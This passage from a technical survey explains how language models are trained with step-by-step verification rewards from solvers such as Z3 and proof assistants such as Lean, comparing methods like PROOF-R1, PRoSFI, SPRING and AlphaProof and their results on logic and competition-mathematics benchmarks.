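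The low success rate also undermines GRPO. When no response in a group has a successful proof, the rewards differ only between correct answers (0.3) and wrong ones (0.1), so training again rewards only the answer. The results fit this explanation. On the hard problems, 92.3% of responses were correct, but only 33.1% were both correct and valid, far below PRoSFI's 76.1% for validity. The paper's text says both figures are lower than with the outcome reward, but its results table shows this only for a set of still harder problems. On the hard problems, accuracy was one point higher than with the outcome reward and validity was 11 points higher.

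Chen, Zhou and Zhang blame the model's size, since most successful Lean systems had used much larger models. Even specialized training doesn't guarantee success at this size. In *Towards Advanced Mathematical Reasoning for LLMs via First-Order Logic Theorem Proving*, Cao, Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model built to write Lean proofs, scored only 4.2% on their set of theorems, which involve mathematical reasoning and may be much harder than ProverQA's problems.

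More recent work shows that small models can learn from Lean under better conditions. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to write Lean proofs for logic problems. Their system supplies the premises and the statement to prove, already written in Lean. They kept only problems whose Lean version passed a check, and they also required true-or-false problems to have a working proof.

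When VeriLogic answers a question, the model can use Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof up to three times. These repairs raised the share of successful proofs from 42.3% to 76.4%. Model size alone therefore does not explain the earlier failure, although VeriLogic's models were also mostly newer than Qwen2.5.

Another difficulty was that calling a prover while the model is generating text slows the process down, because it leaves the GPUs idle. PRoSFI avoids this by checking the records after the response is complete, so that many checks can run at once.

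### Proving that a step is valid

PROOF-R1 uses the same four fields, and it checks a step by searching for a counterexample. It gives Z3 a formula stating that the dependencies are true and the conclusion is false:

dependency 1 ∧ dependency 2 ∧ … ∧ ¬conclusion

If no situation makes this formula true, the formula is unsatisfiable and the step is valid. If Z3 finds a situation that does, that situation is a counterexample to the step.

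In the question about Alex, the premises are:

1. for all x: Engineer(x) ∨ Manager(x) → Access(x)
2. Engineer(Alex)
3. ¬Manager(Alex)

Suppose the model concludes from premises 1 and 2 that Alex has access. Z3 receives these two premises together with ¬Access(Alex). Premise 2 makes "Engineer(Alex) ∨ Manager(Alex)" true, so premise 1 requires Access(Alex), which contradicts the negated conclusion. The formula is unsatisfiable, so the step passes.

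If the model instead concludes from premises 1 and 3 that Alex lacks access, the negated conclusion is Access(Alex). All three formulas are true if Alex is an engineer with access who isn't a manager, so the step fails.

The check uses only the dependencies that a step lists. A step that infers that Alex is an engineer from premise 3 alone therefore also fails, even though that conclusion appears in premise 2.

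The verdicts don't seem to result from errors in Z3. Zhang and colleagues repeated the check on 31,588 steps with another solver, cvc5. The two solvers agreed on all 30,934 steps that they could decide, and most of the others had formulas that the system could not read. Two other provers, veriT and Isabelle, never contradicted Z3. GPT-5.5, which was given only each step's dependencies and conclusion, agreed with the solvers on 1,952 of 1,957 steps.

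### A growing store of accepted conclusions

PROOF-R1 goes through the steps in order and adds each conclusion that passes the check to a store. A later step can always use the original premises, but it can use an earlier conclusion only if that conclusion is in the store.

In one ProverQA problem, Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both, and he has no raw talent, so he must be dedicated. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct concluded that he is not dedicated, then used this to argue that he stays humble. The first step fails because it has a counterexample, and the second fails because it depends on the first step's conclusion, which isn't in the store.

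This rule is stricter than the definition of a valid step, since a step that follows from a rejected conclusion also fails. But it guarantees that if every step supporting the answer passes, the answer follows from the original premises. The first accepted conclusion follows from the premises, the next follows from the premises and the first conclusion, and so on.

The guarantee assumes that the formulas match the English and that the premises don't contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

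PROOF-R1 also checks whether each step applies the rule it names. Without this check, the model could jump from the premises to the answer in one valid step that a reader might find hard to follow. The model must choose from eight rules of inference, such as modus tollens, which allows it to infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". A separate label marks the selection of the final answer. Conclusions that pass the rule check go into a second, stricter store, and a step passes only if the earlier conclusions it uses are in that store.

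Finally, a progress check rejects steps that repeat an earlier conclusion, restate a dependency, or conclude something that is always true, such as "Alex is a manager or he is not". These steps are valid but don't advance the argument. Each step then gets a score:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| The record has the wrong format | 0 |
| The format is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from accepted dependencies | 0.1 |
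| The conclusion follows, but the rule or progress check fails | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1.0 |

Ali and colleagues use a stronger requirement for progress in their system, SPRING. A step counts as novel if it follows from the original premises, differs from each of them, and does not already follow from the accepted steps and the general rules of the puzzle. A conclusion that only combines two earlier conclusions therefore gets no credit for novelty, even if the argument needs it.

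Qwen3-4B-Thinking trained with SPRING solved 73.7% of logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on. The same model solved 66.1% when trained with an outcome reward and the same output format. When the novelty reward was removed from SPRING, the model solved only 61.4%, and its failed responses averaged 49 steps instead of 9. Removing this reward also made SPRING perform worse than the outcome reward on two of the other three models. Checking steps for contradictions is therefore not enough to make a model reason efficiently.

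### Credit for each step

PROOF-R1 gives every step two advantages. The verification advantage is the step's score minus a baseline:

verification advantage = step score − usual score for steps that name the same rule

The baseline is a running average for each rule, because some rules are harder to apply than others. It starts at 0.5 and stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so a step that passes every check always has a positive verification advantage and a step that doesn't follow always has a negative one. At training step 100, separate averages for each rule predicted the scores with an error of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for one average across all rules.

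The answer advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage for a correct or wrong answer, but it goes only to the steps that support that answer. To find them, the system starts at the final conclusion and traces the listed dependencies back to the premises. Steps outside this trace have an answer advantage of zero. The total is:

total advantage = 3 × verification advantage + 1 × answer advantage

Suppose the question about Alex has two more premises, that everyone with access has a badge (4) and that every manager has an office (5), and now asks whether Alex has a badge. One response has the four steps below. Assume that every baseline is 0.5 and that half the responses in the group are correct, which makes the answer advantage +1 for supporting steps.

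| Step | Score | Verification advantage | Answer advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. From premises 1 and 2: Alex has access | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| 2. From premises 2 and 3: Alex is an engineer and not a manager | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 3. From premises 3 and 5: Alex has no office | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4. From step 1 and premise 4: Alex has a badge | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |

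Step 3 denies the antecedent, since people who aren't managers may also have offices. PROOF-R1 discourages this step and reinforces the others. An outcome reward would give all four steps an advantage of +1. PRoSFI would give the whole response a reward of 0.3, although the argument for the answer is valid.

The two advantages can also have opposite signs. With the same baseline, a valid step that supports a wrong answer has a total advantage of 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, so training still reinforces it. An invalid step that supports a correct answer has a total advantage of −1.2 + 1 = −0.2.

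The last result can change on problems that the model rarely solves. If only one of eight responses is correct, its answer advantage is about 2.65, and the invalid step's total becomes about +1.45. Training then reinforces the invalid step, despite its negative verification advantage, because the response reached the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues apply further limits to the credit before each update, so the actual values may be smaller.

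The verification advantage is most useful when the model gets every answer right. All the answer advantages are then zero, so ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but PROOF-R1 can still distinguish good steps from bad ones.

All this credit goes to the records. The prose that the model writes before them receives none, so training can improve it only indirectly.

### Results on ProverQA

Zhang and colleagues trained four models and tested each on 681 ProverQA problems, with three responses per problem. They report the share of steps whose conclusion follows from accepted dependencies, and the rule-verified rate, which is the share that also pass the rule check.

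| Model | Conclusion follows: before | After | Rule-verified: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 54.7% | 9.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.6% | 70.2% | 18.9% | 41.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 82.6% | 95.0% | 52.5% | 87.3% |

Qwen3-8B reached 96.6% and 94.4% after training. Of the four models, only Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B are reasoning models. The two weaker models improved mostly in applying the named rules. The share of conclusions that followed rose by less than five percentage points.

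The gap between strong and weak models was even wider on the hard problems. The rule-verified rate reached 90.2% for Qwen3-8B but only 19.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A weak model seldom writes a fully correct step, so it has few successes to learn from. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write their own queries for Z3 and to use unsatisfiability as evidence. Similarly, this training helped most when the starting model could already use the solver, but inconsistently.

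The 90.2% rate is per step, so if errors were independent, only about 54% of six-step chains would pass the rule check at every step. The true share may well be higher, because a rejected step also causes the steps that depend on it to fail, so errors cluster.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn and tested the results on the hard problems.

| Model and training | Correct answers | Conclusion follows | Rule-verified |
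|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full method | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
| Without verification | 37.9% | 40.2% | 11.7% |
| Without tracing support for the answer | 41.4% | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| Without verification | 90.3% | 82.5% | 57.7% |
| Without tracing support for the answer | 89.6% | 93.6% | 85.7% |

This is better evidence for step feedback than the PRoSFI comparison, because all the versions wrote the same kind of records. For Qwen3-8B, verification raised accuracy by only about two points, while it raised the share of conclusions that followed logically by 11 points and the rule-verified rate by 32. However, these rates come from the same checks that supplied the reward, so they may have risen partly because the model followed the required rules and format more closely.

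Zhang and colleagues suggest that verification matters more to the accuracy of weak models, while tracing matters more to the accuracy of strong ones. The evidence for strong models is thin, because the two reduced versions differ by 0.7 points on Qwen3-8B, or about four responses out of 600.

On Qwen3-8B, two methods that need no training, LogicAgent and Graph of Verification, were slightly more accurate than PROOF-R1. Both call the model several times to reason, check and choose an answer. LogicAgent generated about 12,600 tokens per response and Graph of Verification about 9,100. PROOF-R1 generated about 1,200, no more than the original model.

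Checking the steps added little training time. For Qwen3-8B, 100 updates took 4.86 hours, compared with 4.70 hours for GRPO with a reward for answers and format. Xu and colleagues had avoided online reinforcement learning for LogicReward because its checks were too slow, but PROOF-R1 needs no translation and each of its checks is small.

The results for PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 are not comparable, even though both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues kept the "uncertain" problems, used smaller batches, and trained a small set of added weights. They had to rebuild PRoSFI from its description because its code was not public, and their version answered only 38.6% of the hard problems correctly. This result doesn't establish whether the original method is weak, but it suggests that PRoSFI's success depends on the training setup.

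### Whether separate credit helps

VeriLogic tests more directly how to assign credit. For each question, the model writes one argument that the statement is true, one that it is false, and one that the premises don't settle it. The first two include Lean proofs. Each argument receives its own reward, so credit is assigned to units larger than a step but smaller than a response. The whole response receives another reward for its final answer and format.

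The VeriLogic team changed only which text received these rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B and measured its average accuracy on six datasets, without repairing proofs.

| Text that receives each argument's reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The argument itself | 93.7% |
| The whole response | 90.8% |
| A random passage of the same length | 86.9% |
| The opposite argument (true and false swapped) | 72.8% |
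| No separate rewards, only the reward for the whole response | 92.7% |

Spreading detailed rewards over the whole response was worse than leaving them out, but assigning them correctly helped by only one point. In another control, training with random rewards gave 91.9%, 0.8 points below training with the meaningful reward for the whole response. Differences this small are weak evidence. The larger drops show that misdirected credit does harm, which is a risk for any system that has to match feedback to particular passages. The test measured only answers, so it can't show whether separate credit made the arguments more valid.

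Zhang and colleagues calculated how the verification and answer advantages would each change the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured the angle between the two changes. An angle of 0° would mean that the changes point in the same direction, and 180° that they point in opposite directions. The angle was 96.6° in the early layers and 126.6° in the last layer, so the two signals partly conflict.

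Some conflict between the verification and answer signals is unavoidable when valid steps lead to wrong answers and invalid steps lead to correct ones. The combined update was still at less than 90° to the verification signal in all 196 parts of the network examined, and to the answer signal in 195 of them. A small enough update in that direction should therefore improve both step validity and answer accuracy.

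### Problems without ready-made formulas

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 both give the model the premises and answer options as formulas alongside the English. The model can reason from the formulas alone, without having to interpret ambiguous sentences or decide which background facts a reader would assume. Most questions outside such datasets have no formulas. ProverQA's problems are also synthetic, with a small set of logical operations and a definite answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks leave out ambiguity, background knowledge and implied meaning.

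SPRING removes part of this help. The model translates the clues into formulas itself, and Z3 checks its steps against those formulas. Z3 first tests whether the formulas are consistent and lead to exactly one answer. If they fail this test, the response can earn credit only for its format and final answer.

SPRING still gives one reward to the whole response. A correct answer contributes 0.6, and good steps contribute up to 0.7, or half that if the answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B trained with this reward reached 93.1% accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles, compared with 77.1% when trained with the same output format and an outcome reward. On human-written questions from law school admission tests, it scored 73.9% and 67.3%, respectively.

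These results suggest that step feedback can improve answers even when the model translates the clues itself. They are weaker evidence that it makes steps more valid, because Ali and colleagues did not report how often the steps were valid after training on outcomes alone. A misread clue can also pass Z3's test if the translated clues still lead to exactly one answer, and Z3 then accepts steps that follow from the wrong premises.

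## Training inside a proof assistant

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a model writes its whole proof in a formal language, and the software checks all of it. Unlike in LogicReward or VeriCoT, the verdict on a step therefore doesn't depend on a translation of that step. Someone still has to translate the theorem itself, unless it is already stated formally.

### Goals and tactics

A Lean proof starts with some hypotheses and a goal, which is the statement to prove. The rest is a sequence of commands called tactics. A tactic can finish a goal, replace it with new goals that together imply it, or add a new fact to the hypotheses. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

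In the question about Alex, the three premises become hypotheses h1, h2 and h3, and the goal is that Alex has access. Three tactics prove it.

| Tactic | Effect | Remaining goal |
|---|---|---|
| apply h1 | Uses the rule that engineers and managers have access | Alex is an engineer or a manager |
| left | Chooses the first half of the "or" | Alex is an engineer |
| exact h2 | Uses the premise that Alex is an engineer | None |

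*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) explains that Lean parses the text of each tactic, matches the tactic with the hypotheses and library theorems it names, and works out the new goals. If the last tactic were "exact h3", Lean would report an error, because h3 does not state that Alex is an engineer. The tactics together build a complete record of the argument, called a proof term. A small core program, the kernel, then checks it.

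A tactic may be valid and still not help the model prove the goal. If the model writes "right" instead of "left", it must then prove that Alex is a manager. Lean accepts this step because a proof that Alex is a manager would also prove that he is an engineer or a manager. But by h3 he is not a manager, so the model cannot finish the proof this way.

Kim and Yun give a harder example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), about functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called "omega", a tactic for linear arithmetic with integers. Lean reported its first error at that call. The earlier tactics were all valid, but they left a goal about an unknown function, which omega can't handle.

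### Rewards for complete proofs

The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 if it does not. Like an outcome reward, it is a single number for the whole response. But a proof with an invalid step fails, so the model can't earn this reward through a lucky answer. However, a proof with one small error at the end gets 0, the same as a nonsensical one.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, was an early model trained by online reinforcement learning with this reward. Kim and Yun retested it with 64 attempts at each problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed. Reinforcement learning had raised its score only slightly, from 47.5% to 48.8% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean, and from about 15% to 17.4% on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. A model has to find some complete proofs before it can learn from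 this reward, as Chen, Zhou and Zhang's failed attempt with Lean also suggests.

AlphaProof, a 2024 Google DeepMind system, found far more proofs by combining a model with a search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A 3-billion-parameter network reads the current goals and hypotheses, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards those that fail, and continues from the most promising results.

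Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts. If the branches need three and five tactics, they lower the score by five points, not eight. This encourages the system to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

There were too few formal problems to train on, so Hubert and colleagues had a Gemini model translate about a million problems into Lean. The model wrote many versions of each, producing about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. The team discarded failed attempts, so the network learned only from finished proofs and disproofs. Training therefore never directly penalized an invalid tactic and never rewarded a valid one in a failed attempt. Lean's check on each tactic guided the search instead.

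The network's estimate of the remaining proof length indicates progress, which Lean's check does not. After "right" in the proof about Alex, a well-trained network should estimate that the proof is very far from complete, so the search should move to another branch.

AlphaProof does extra training for each of the hardest problems. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on these before returning to the original. The table shows how its results improved with more computing time on Google's TPU chips.

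| Computing time per problem | MiniF2F | Past IMO problems, except geometry | Putnam competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. Another system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning had taken about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the training problems another 100,000.

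Systems in 2026 went well beyond this. AxiomProver, built by the startup Axiom, translates problems from ordinary language into Lean and develops proofs, while a separate checker verifies every step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In *Updates* (2026), an Axiom employee writing as gasstationmanager reports that the company's prover solved all 12 problems in a Putnam competition with Lean proofs. The prover also led the leaderboard on Lean's website in September 2026, having solved 264 hard formalisation problems. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus and autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Lean's timeline.

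Difficult formal proofs may no longer require specialized training. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes a general-purpose AI with no special training for theorem proving. The AI rewrote zlib, a file compression library, in Lean and then proved that the new code is correct for every possible input.

### A reward for each tactic

Kim and Yun used Lean's error messages to give each tactic its own score. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and a further fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 theorems with GRPO. The models wrote only Lean, with no prose, and made four attempts at each theorem. Every tactic in an attempt received one of three scores:

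- 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof failed but the tactic came before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contained the first error or came after it

The model writes from left to right, so everything after an error builds on that error. Kim and Yun therefore mark every later tactic as failed too. This can be too harsh when a proof has separate branches, since a tactic may correctly prove one goal after an error in the proof of another.

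The tactic's advantage is its score minus the share of the four attempts that succeeded. This advantage applies only to the tactic's first token, which usually belongs to a keyword such as "apply" or "have" and largely determines how the proof continues. Every token also receives the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole proof.

Suppose one of the four attempts succeeds and another has an error in the third of its five tactics. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the attempt with the error has a whole-proof advantage of −0.58.

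| Tactic in the failed attempt | Score | Tactic advantage | Total on first token | Total on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 2. Accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 3. First error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 4. After the error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 5. After the error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −0.58 |

In the successful attempt, the total is +2.48 on the first token of each tactic and +1.73 on the others.

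The two valid tactics are discouraged almost as strongly as the error. The difference matters more when all four attempts fail. Ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal, while this method discourages the error and everything after it twice as strongly as the tactics before it. Unlike PROOF-R1, which can reinforce a valid step that supports a wrong answer, this method never reinforces a valid tactic in a failed proof. Kim and Yun's theoretical argument points towards positive credit for tactics before the error, because a proof's chance of success grows with each tactic that passes, but these tactics received negative scores in their experiments.

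Here are the results for STP-Lean, with 32 or 64 attempts at each problem.

| Further training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof reward | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Whole-proof and tactic rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| The same, but with a score of −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

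With 64 attempts, the full method gained 2.5 points on MiniF2F and none on ProofNet. It beat the whole-proof reward on MiniF2F by 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 test problems. For the DeepSeek model, the margin was 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. With tactic rewards alone, STP-Lean reached only 56.8% on MiniF2F, barely above its starting score.

The last row of the table is the best test of whether Lean's verdicts on individual tactics helped. In that row, the model receives −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof, so it gets no information about where the error was. It still did about as well on MiniF2F as the model trained with those verdicts, better with 32 attempts and worse with 64. On ProofNet, distinguishing between tactics raised the score by about one point. Some of the improvement on MiniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on each tactic's first token.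 When Kim and Yun spread the tactic advantage over all the tactic's tokens, the score with 64 attempts fell to 57.8%, almost the same as with the whole-proof reward.

These experiments were small, taking less than a day on four GPUs, and a larger run or different scores might show a clearer benefit. Scoring the tactics adds almost no computation because Lean has to check each proof anyway.

### What a checked proof guarantees

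If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its hypotheses and Lean's axioms. This guarantee comes from Lean rather than the model, which may have failed dozens of times before finding the proof.

The proof must also be complete. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the result. Hubert and colleagues therefore rechecked each final AlphaProof proof with the standard Lean program and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three usual axioms. The guarantee also depends on the kernel being correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof.

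Like Isabelle, Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the problem is to prove that a − b is at least 0. If the translation declares a and b to be natural numbers, the statement becomes trivial, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0 (it gives 3 − 5 = 0). The proof would be valid, but it would not show that a is at least b. A mistranslation can also make the hypotheses contradict each other, in which case any conclusion can be proved from them.

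Mistranslations were common in AlphaProof's training data. Before the 2024 IMO, a panel of Lean experts checked the translation system's output on 50 IMO problems and 50 Putnam problems, and judged 60% of the IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam translations correct. For the IMO problems, the rate was 81% in algebra but 33% in combinatorics. These figures are more than two years old, and newer models probably translate much better.

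A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, because Lean still checks proofs of the formal statement correctly. If the mistake makes the statement false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. But a proof of the wrong statement is useless to someone who wants the original problem solved. Hubert and colleagues had experts translate the 2024 IMO problems by hand and tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of MiniF2F.

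Even if a theorem is faithfully translated into Lean, a Lean proof of it doesn't show that the original written proof is valid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating the argument that a person or model wrote. An AI that has to produce a proof Lean accepts can change the argument, and so repair or avoid an invalid step in the original.

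Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. The Lean proof still establishes the formal statement, but it does not show whether the prose steps are valid. A training reward for prose would have the same weakness if it came from a Lean proof that another model had loosely based on the text.

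Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. So no program can translate all mathematical texts faithfully. This worst-case result doesn't indicate how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

### Learned judges for formal proofs

Checking a whole proof in Lean gives no credit for partial progress, so some researchers want to add a trained judge that can tell promising failed proofs from hopeless ones. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing models could judge Lean proofs. It used 250 pairs of proofs of MiniF2F problems, each with one correct proof and one incorrect proof. The incorrect proofs were of five kinds, with 50 pairs each.

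The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the correct proof both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 59.8%. When it scored each proof separately, it gave the correct one a higher score in 70.1% of pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 39.7% on the paired test, and the best model built for proving theorems, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 24.4%.

| Incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B |
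|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 28% | 8% |
| Comments that defend the faulty reasoning | 52% | 34% | 28% |
| Python code instead of Lean | 72% | 100% | 46% |
| Mistakes typical of language models | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| Long and sophisticated, but wrong | 60% | 2% | 22% |

CompassJudger, a model trained to compare responses, always rejected proofs in the wrong language but almost always chose long, impressive-looking incorrect proofs over correct ones. Some models chose mostly by position. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that the specialized models judge badly because their developers trained them to produce correct proofs, not to find errors.

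All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote or edited the incorrect proofs, which may have affected its score. A more basic limitation is that Lean can already separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. A judge would be useful for recognizing which of two failed proofs is closer to success, but the benchmark contains no such pairs. The results are still a good reason not to replace Lean's check with one of these judges.

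### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 of them, with full solutions to 63% of those. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers include some Lean code.

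OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean catches this kind of mistake, but three papers are too few to show that including Lean code helps. If errors were equally common in papers with and without code, all three withdrawn papers would lack code about one time in six. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

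Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main result. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena looks at 290 theorems that come with code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result. It had published the code that went with each paper, some of it apparently unfinished.

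A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena recommended several tests for Lean code written by AI and noted that nobody had run them systematically in many cases, including OpenAI's release.

Producing formal proofs is no longer the main obstacle. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at formal proof, but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

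### How developers trained these models

Developers have published much more about some of these models than about others. Google DeepMind described AlphaProof's training in detail, including the rewards, data and computing time. Kim and Yun did the same for their much smaller experiments. DeepSeek explained how it trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs in prose, with a language model as judge. That model's strong competition results show that a model can do well without rewards from a proof assistant.

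OpenAI has not published how it trained the model behind the October manuscripts. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covers the Lean proofs, the number of problems attempted and the computing time, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result. It comes with ten summaries of the model's reasoning but does not mention the training rewards. OpenAI may have used Lean to produce some of those rewards, or only to check finished proofs.

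Asher (2025) reported on a Lean forum that the model OpenAI used on the 2025 IMO problems worked without tools, including Lean. The report doesn't cover how OpenAI trained that model, and the October model is more than a year newer, so it can't establish that Lean played no part in the newer model, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of this. The published accounts of AxiomProver also explain how it solves a problem but not what feedback it learned from. The success of these systems therefore doesn't show how much step feedback from a proof assistant contributes. The best direct comparison remains Kim and Yun's, which found a lead of about three problems.

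## Transfer to harder problems and new rules of logic

Most of the results for PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 come from new problems in the dataset used for training. A high score on such problems doesn't show that the skill extends beyond that dataset. For example, in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ProofWriter, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct proofs. On test problems from the same generator as the training problems, the model's share of correct proofs rose from almost zero to as much as 93.5%, compared with 79.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

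Transfer within deduction can take four forms:

- Longer proofs: the problem uses familiar rules but needs more steps than the training problems.
- New wording: the rules are familiar, but a different author or program wrote the sentences.
- Unseen inference rules: some steps need a rule that no training problem used.
- A different kind of puzzle: the task itself changes, for example from judging whether a statement follows to working out who is lying.

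One test can combine several of these.

| Training problems | Test problems | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| ProverQA (PRoSFI) | ProverQA-Extra | Difficulty, probably longer proofs, and the model that wrote the stories |
| Knights and knaves, 3–7 islanders (PRoSFI) | Knights and knaves, 2–8 islanders | Size only |
| ProverQA (PROOF-R1) | ProofWriter | Wording and generator |
| ProverQA (PROOF-R1) | FOLIO | Wording and seven inference rules |

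### Harder ProverQA problems

Chen, Zhou and Zhang used ProverQA's generator to make ProverQA-Extra, a set of 128 problems harder than any in the original dataset, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writing the stories. They used it to test three models trained on the original ProverQA problems.

| Reward in training | Hard: correct | Hard: correct and valid | Extra: correct | Extra: correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
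| Outcome only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

PRoSFI kept most of its advantage. Its rate of correct and valid responses fell by about a quarter, while the outcome-trained model's fell by almost half. The model trained to write Lean proofs lost its whole lead over the outcome-trained model.

PRoSFI's answers were almost as accurate on the harder problems, but the share of its correct answers that came with valid reasoning fell from 82% to 61%. Longer proofs could explain this even if each step were as reliable as before. If errors are independent, proofs about twice as long would produce a fall from 76.1% to 56.1%. The paper doesn't give the length of the new proofs, so it is unclear whether the steps also became less reliable.

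### Knights and knaves with one more islander

For the knights-and-knaves experiment, Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained a model again, on puzzles with three to seven islanders. The paper presents the experiment as evidence that PRoSFI "generalizes". It shows that a developer can reuse the method on another kind of problem, but not that a model trained on ProverQA gets better at these puzzles.

The test puzzles had two to eight islanders, so only the smallest and largest sizes were new.

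| Islanders | Outcome only: correct and valid | PRoSFI: correct and valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (not in training) | 64.8% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 90.3% |
| 7 | 53.9% | 86.3% |
| 8 (not in training) | 47.9% | 80.9% |

PRoSFI led by 32 points on puzzles with seven islanders and by 33 on puzzles with eight. Both models lost between five and six points from seven to eight, which suggests that PRoSFI made valid reasoning more common but did not slow its decline as the puzzles grew.

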